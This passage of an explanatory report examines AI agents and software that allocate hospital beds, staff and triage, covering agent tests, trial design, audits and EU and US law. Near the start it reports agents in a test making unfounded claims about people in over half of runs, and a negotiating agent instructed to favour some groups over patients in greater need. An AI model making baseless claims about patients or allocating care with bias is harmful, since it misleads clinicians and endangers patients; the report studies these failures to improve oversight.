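In another test, agents placed shared food orders and booked group trips, and putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference. The main problem was that the ordering agent often placed the order before the request that mattered reached it, although other agents nearly always sent that request. The researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams and blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. With this block, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it. A hospital could use a similar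 check to stop a bed agent from assigning a shared room before it has read a nurse's message that the patient needs isolation.

In that test, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that it had no basis for in 58% of the Opus 5 runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 runs. Opus 5 identified these claims, including the ones in its own runs, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. If the real rate is anywhere near this, a hospital would need to check patients' charts before trusting what their agents said about how ill they were.

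### Can a fair agent correct a biased one?

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate how to divide three intensive care beds, two ventilators, nursing hours and other resources among eight patients. One agent received texts on an ethical theory, such as helping the worst off first. The other received either no such guidance or instructions to favour some demographic groups over patients in greater need. The study ran 600 debates of three rounds each, using the models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

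The researchers conclude that fairness can emerge from negotiation, but their main results give limited support for this. They scored each agent's final plan by the share of needs it met for the worst-served patient. When the first agent had texts on helping the worst off, the average scores were:

| Opponent | First agent's plan | Opponent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical guidance | 0.67 | 0.37 |
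| Biased instructions | 0.59 | 0.06 |

After three rounds of debate, the biased agent's plan still left the worst-served patient with almost nothing. The other agent's plan was also slightly worse than the one it produced against an opponent without biased instructions. Someone would still have to choose between the two plans, and the biased one would be a terrible choice. The main results don't include the biased agent's opening plans, so they don't show how much the debate changed them.

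The scoring is also lenient, because any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need. A patient who needs 20 hours of nursing and gets one hour counts as fully served.

Chaki and colleagues connect the agents' failure to agree on a fair plan with Arrow's theorem. Under this theorem, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But the researchers had instructed the biased agent to be biased, so the theorem isn't needed to explain why it stayed that way. A hospital could avoid the problem by excluding such an agent from the decision.

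Even the agents given ethical guidance didn't reliably follow it. Those told to help the worst off scored 0.67 for the worst-served patient, lower than the 0.74 scored by those told to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients. An agent told to follow a principle may therefore not produce the plan that best satisfies it.

### One agent in charge

In the simulated clinic, a single coordinator had clear advantages because it received every call and couldn't leave a patient for another agent to deal with. These advantages probably carry over to hospitals, where information about one patient is often spread across several departments, but they may not be as large or as small as in the tests. Models released since then may move routine appointments more readily. The researchers also developed the scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which helps isolate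 coordination problems but may make a coordinator look better than it would elsewhere.

The clinic also posed an easier ethical problem than most hospitals face. In the warfarin scenario, six patients need a test that day and six people have routine reviews, so a coordinator can help every urgent patient without having to choose between two people like Mrs Ortiz and Mr Bell.

Routine patients still lose something when their appointments are moved. One of them, Doris Ashcote, has already had her annual review rescheduled twice, and the clinic's memo forbids moving the same patient twice for someone more urgent. Yet moving her again would count as a success as long as she got another appointment, however late.

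Even if a hospital puts one agent in charge of its calendar, patients may use agents of their own. If many of those run on the same model, they could all react to the same information in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads, where more traffic meant a longer trip. Each day a message named the road that had been quieter the day before. When the researchers added a warning that others might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average trip rose from 64 minutes to 95. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction but didn't stay on one road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, trips averaged 80 minutes for agents and 44 for people.

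Patients' agents might respond the same way to a message that one emergency department is quieter than another. Patients who use agents could then wait longer than those who choose for themselves, and a citywide average waiting time would not show the difference.

A coordinator also needs a fair objective, and the wording of a request can set that objective without anybody noticing. In the treasure experiment, the standard the models used depended largely on how a question was worded. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly compared it with an equal share or with what others had. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the split was already envy-free. If a manager tells a coordinator to clear the emergency department by midnight, that objective leaves out Mr Chen, who is getting worse on a ward upstairs.

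## How should an allocation system be tested, audited and regulated?

A randomised trial, like an overall average, can hide the patients who wait longer. Most trials assume no interference, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else in the study. A shared queue, like the one in the Istanbul triage trial, breaks this assumption because moving one patient forward makes the comparison group wait longer.

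### A comparison group in the same queue

The clinician in the earlier queueing example spends an average of 10 minutes on each case and has a traffic intensity of 0.8, so every patient waits 40 minutes on average. Suppose a new tool flags 20% of patients. To test it, researchers move a random half of the flagged patients to the front and leave the other half in their usual place for comparison.

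The patients who move forward are 10% of all arrivals, so their load is 0.08. The formulas for two classes of patients then give

8 / (1 − 0.08) = 8.7 minutes for those who move forward, and

8 / ((1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.8)) = 43.5 minutes for everyone else.

| Patients | Wait with no tool | Wait during the trial | Wait if all flagged patients go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, moved forward | 40 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
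| Flagged, left in place | 40 | 43.5 | – |
| Unflagged | 40 | 43.5 | 47.6 |

The trial measures a saving of 34.8 minutes, but full use of the tool would save flagged patients only 30.5. Most of the overestimate arises because the comparison patients wait 3.5 minutes longer than they would have without the trial. The rest arises because the patients who move forward have fewer people ahead of them than they would under full use.

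Unflagged patients also wait 3.5 minutes longer during the trial, but 7.6 minutes longer once the hospital uses the tool fully. So even a trial that measured their delay would miss more than half of it. A trial also has to measure patients' health, because waiting times can't show whether the tool moved the right patients forward.

A trial can also miss a real benefit. Suppose a different tool shortens each case from 10 minutes to 9, and the clinician uses it for a random half of patients, seen in order of arrival. Patients in both groups queue behind the same mix of cases, so both groups wait about 30 minutes and the trial shows no difference. If the clinician used the tool for everyone, the wait would fall from 40 minutes without the tool to 23.

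Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, describe a similar underestimate in data centres, where scheduling rules send computing jobs to less busy machines. If jobs under a good rule and a worse one share machines, the good rule shortens queues for both. One statistical correction accounts for knock-on delays by adding up the waits of later jobs after each decision. But in their simulations its results typically varied 50 to 500 times as much as those of a simple comparison. Even at 50 times, a trial would need 2,500 times as many patients to be equally precise. Jia and colleagues reduce the variation by combining data on waiting times and queue lengths, but have tested this only in simulations.

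Using a tool for one patient can also change how staff treat others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that this kind of spillover occurs whenever a judge's response to a tool depends on earlier cases. A triage nurse who sees recommendations for half of her patients may start grading the other half differently.

### Randomising wards, hospitals or weeks

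Researchers can avoid most of this interference by turning the tool on or off for everyone who shares the resource. For a tool that directs nurses' time, that may mean everyone on a ward. For one that affects intensive care beds, it probably means the whole hospital, because wards with and without the tool would otherwise compete for the same beds.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of software that advises people on decisions, about half of them in medicine. Only 11 trials randomised groups of decision-makers. Three-quarters of the 274 took place in a laboratory or used written cases, where there is usually no queue for the software's advice to affect.

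The main cost is sample size, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has m patients and r is the correlation between their outcomes, a trial with n patients is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

patients randomised one at a time. With 20 wards, 500 patients on each and a correlation of 0.01, a trial of 10,000 people is worth about 1,670. Following twice as many patients on the same wards raises this only to about 1,820, while doubling the number of wards raises it to about 3,340. A trial that has to randomise whole hospitals therefore needs many hospitals, which is probably why such trials are rare.

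A single hospital can run a switchback trial instead, alternating between periods with the tool and periods without it. Ride-hailing and delivery companies often do this, as Li, Johari and colleagues explain in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (2023). All patients are under the same rule at any moment, but each period starts with the queue left by the previous one. A waiting room may clear overnight, but patients can stay in a bed for a week, so a trial of bed software should use periods of several weeks and ignore the first days of each. A year has only 13 four-week periods, so a bad flu season could easily distort the comparison.

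Li and colleagues modelled a single queue and found that researchers can often get a more accurate answer from a switchback trial by including how often the server was idle, which the usual analysis leaves out. Their example is a business choosing a price, so a hospital would need its own version of the model.

Enrolling more patients can make a trial less likely to detect a benefit. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) examines programmes in which limited staff respond when someone needs help. One is Keheala, which contacts tuberculosis patients in Kenya who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. If a trial adds patients without adding staff, people wait longer for help and benefit less. Beyond a certain point, the loss of benefit outweighs the advantage of a larger sample.

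A deterioration alert might succeed in a trial with a well-staffed rapid response team, but the same alert could fail at a hospital where the team is always busy. Trials should therefore report how long staff took to respond. Boutilier and colleagues recommend setting spare staff capacity in proportion to the square root of the workload. If a team with enough work for four people has two extra, a team with enough work for 16 needs about four extra.

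Some hospitals may not want to order sick patients at random. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose a compromise, which they illustrate with a US housing programme. Their method randomly assigns people to priority queues based on their risk scores, so that those most in need still get help first. In a hospital, this could show how much an earlier bed helps different patients, but not how much longer everyone else waits.

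### Auditing a bed agent

A trial covers one period, but staffing, patients and software keep changing. Ferzana argues that hospitals should regularly reassess allocation systems and document how they estimate benefit. There seems to be no standard way to do this. The steps below are for an agent that assigns every free bed in the invented hospital.

1. List everyone who shares the beds or the staff around them. Besides boarding patients, this includes people in the emergency waiting room, patients already on the wards, intensive care patients who may have to move out, people at home waiting for surgery, and nurses. *Framework for identification and measurement of spillover effects in policy implementation* distinguishes intended from unintended effects, and effects on the target group from effects on others. Late medicines on a ward would be an unintended effect on people outside the target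 group.
2. Simulate the agent on last winter's records before using it, as multi-QuCAD does for scans. Include days when the hospital was nearly full, since delays to other patients are largest then.
3. Run the agent silently for a few weeks. It records its recommendations while staff assign beds as usual, so the hospital can see where the two disagree.
4. Log each decision once the agent is live. The record should show the free bed, all the candidates, the agent's ranking, what staff did and their reason for any override.
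5. Identify displaced patients by replaying the log under the old rule.
6. Report waits and outcomes for each group on the list, with breakdowns by age, sex, race, disability and language. Report nurses' workload for the same weeks.
7. Before seeing any results, set limits at which the agent must stop.

Replaying the log matters because one decision can delay several patients. Suppose patients A, B and C arrive in that order, and beds become free at 7, 9 and 11 p.m. If the agent gives C the first bed, C gains four hours while A and B lose two hours each. A log that recorded only the runner-up for the 7 p.m. bed would include A but omit B.

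The hospital can check the log with Little's law, which says that the average number of people waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If two patients an hour start boarding and the log gives an average wait of 5.6 hours, about 11 patients should be boarding at a time. If nurses usually count 15, the real average wait is about 7.5 hours, perhaps because staff start the clock late.

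After several months of alternating periods, the invented audit might look like this:

| Group | Measure | Agent off | Agent on | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boarding patients | Hours until a bed | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Boarding patients aged 80 or over | Hours until a bed | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Patients already on wards | Vital signs taken over an hour late | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| Patients moved out of intensive care | Returns within two days | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
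| People waiting for surgery | Operations cancelled per week | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Ward nurses | Arrivals and departures per nurse per shift | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Boarding times fell by 20% overall but rose by an hour for the fifth of boarders who, like Mrs Ortiz, are 80 or over. The agent therefore has to stop. The hospital could then look for the cause. Perhaps the agent favours patients who will leave soon, because their beds become free again sooner. A cap on waiting times might solve the problem, though it would reduce the overall improvement.

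Limits also produce false alarms. If the hospital moves 200 patients out of intensive care each month, the 3% limit is six returns. Even if the underlying return rate stayed at 2%, six or more patients would return in about one month in five by chance. The hospital should count rare events over longer periods. It should also reserve automatic stops for a few serious measures, because if 20 independent measures each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The other measures could trigger a review.

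Stopping the agent is safe only if staff can still assign beds without it. The hospital should practise this regularly, ideally on a quiet day, so that staff are prepared if the agent fails on a busy one.

### When staff overrule the agent

Counting staff overrides is a poor way to judge whether they help, though hospitals often point to them as a safeguard. Suppose 10 of the agent's 100 recommendations are bad, and two charge nurses each override 10 recommendations. The first corrects 8 of the bad ones. If the other 2 overrides make things worse, the number of bad decisions falls from 10 to 4. The second chooses at random, correcting 1 bad recommendation and spoiling 9 good ones, which raises the number to 18.

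Reviewers could tell these nurses apart by judging a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones staff had changed. The sample has to include recommendations that staff accepted, because those contain the errors nobody caught. The TriageGO study suggests that nurses do differ in this way.

Staff are most likely to correct an error when they know something the software doesn't, have time to think about it and can choose another option. A nurse who has just seen a patient struggling to breathe may know more than the last recorded oxygen level shows. But the same nurse may accept every recommendation when there are six beds to fill in ten minutes. Requiring a long written reason for each override makes this more likely, so the log should let staff choose from a short list of reasons.

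People's use of a tool also changes with experience. Wang and Baiocchi discuss automation bias, in which people rely on a tool too much, and alert fatigue, in which they start ignoring it. Other people learn when to trust it. Measuring these changes takes four measurements, but most trials make two. The figures here are invented.

| Situation | Bad bed decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Staff have never used the agent | 12 |
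| Staff use it for the first time | 8 |
| Staff have used it for six months | 10 |
| Staff have used it for six months, then lose it | 15 |

A trial comparing only staff who always had the agent with staff who never had it would show two fewer bad decisions per 100 after six months. It would not show that half the initial benefit had worn off, which a better screen or fewer alerts might fix, or that staff had become worse at working without the agent. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some staff always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed examined how the effect changed with use or what happened after the tool was gone.

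A charge nurse with seconds to decide can't reasonably answer for an objective that managers chose months earlier and that leaves out ward patients, even though the person who clicked "accept" is the easiest to blame when a decision harms a patient. A fairer division would make the maker responsible for whether the software works as described, and the hospital responsible for the software's objective and limits and for the number of staff. Clinicians would answer for problems they noticed, or should have noticed, and had the time and authority to fix. It is unclear whether courts would divide the blame this way. The hospital can at least name one person who must read the audit and has the power to stop the software, so that nobody assumes someone else is checking it.

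### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use of AI, but as of December 2026 the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

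The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out. Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate duty for systems intended for public authorities to comply.

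The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, give examples of what counts:

- Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. If it counts as a medical device, the rules for devices apply, so a more clinical tool may face the later date.
- Software that estimates patients' healing time for bed management doesn't count as emergency triage.
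- Neither does software that schedules medical appointments, because it doesn't deal with life-threatening emergencies.
- Software that assigns shifts using workers' punctuality or how often they decline shifts is high-risk. Software that assigns tasks using only availability and required qualifications generally isn't.

The invented bed agent falls between these examples. It does more than estimate healing times, since it chooses between Mrs Ortiz and Mr Bell, both in the emergency department. That looks like prioritising emergency patients, but its maker might call it an efficiency tool. Under the 2026 amendment, software intended only to make a service more efficient isn't a "safety component" of a product, even though it can leave someone on a trolley for longer. Whether software fits that description depends on the purpose its maker states.

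Nurse-scheduling software could also be high-risk even if it doesn't use data on behaviour, because the draft guidelines include decisions that affect the terms of someone's work, such as refusing leave or significantly changing regular hours. This protects nurses as workers. Software that only calculates how many nurses a ward needs doesn't clearly fit any of these examples, although an underestimate can harm every patient on the ward.

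A system can still be high-risk even if a person must approve each decision. For example, the guidelines treat software that picks out calls about life-threatening emergencies from a queue as high-risk, even when a human call-taker decides what to do.

### What US law covers

The US has no equivalent list. A federal rule issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A search for such inputs would have missed the bias in the care-management model that predicted costs, but the general ban on discrimination could still apply.

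According to the government's explanation, the rule covers tools that allocate resources to patients, but not tools for patient scheduling, facilities management or staffing. It would probably cover a system that allocates beds by ranking patients by clinical need, but would not cover a staff rota program.

The FDA regulates software only if it is a medical device. A 2016 law excludes administrative software, such as programs for admissions and appointments, so the FDA doesn't regulate most bed and staffing software. The law also excludes software that advises clinicians if they can check the basis for its recommendations, provided it doesn't analyse medical images or signals. The stroke tools analyse scans, so they need FDA clearance. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance for some tools that give only one recommendation. Triage software that works from vital signs and medical history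 is harder to classify, because a nurse may have only seconds to check the basis for a recommendation.

| Software | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Covered by the US discrimination rule? | Regulated by the FDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether staff can check its reasoning |
| Bed assignment | Unclear | Probably, if it ranks patients by clinical need | Usually not |
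| Appointment scheduling | Not as emergency triage | No | No |
| Nurse scheduling | Yes, if it uses behaviour or affects terms of work | No | No |
| Number of nurses per ward | Unclear | No | Usually not |

### What displaced patients can claim

None of these laws gives patients a general right to know that software put someone else ahead of them. The US rule covers only discriminatory reasons, so a bed agent that delays patients of every background equally can delay them a great deal without breaking it. FDA clearance of a scan-triage tool concerns how well and how quickly it finds its target disease. Mastrianni and colleagues built multi-QuCAD to estimate how long such tools delay other patients, but it's a research tool that makers don't have to use.

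The AI Act comes closest. As adopted in 2024, it requires public bodies and private providers of public services to identify, before using a listed high-risk system, the groups of people it is likely to affect. A hospital that took this seriously would include the patients who wait longer. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if it was based on such a system. If the decision was about him, Mr Bell could probably ask why he had to wait. But if the hospital recorded only that Mrs Ortiz got the bed, it could argue that it made no decision about Mr Bell that it could explain.
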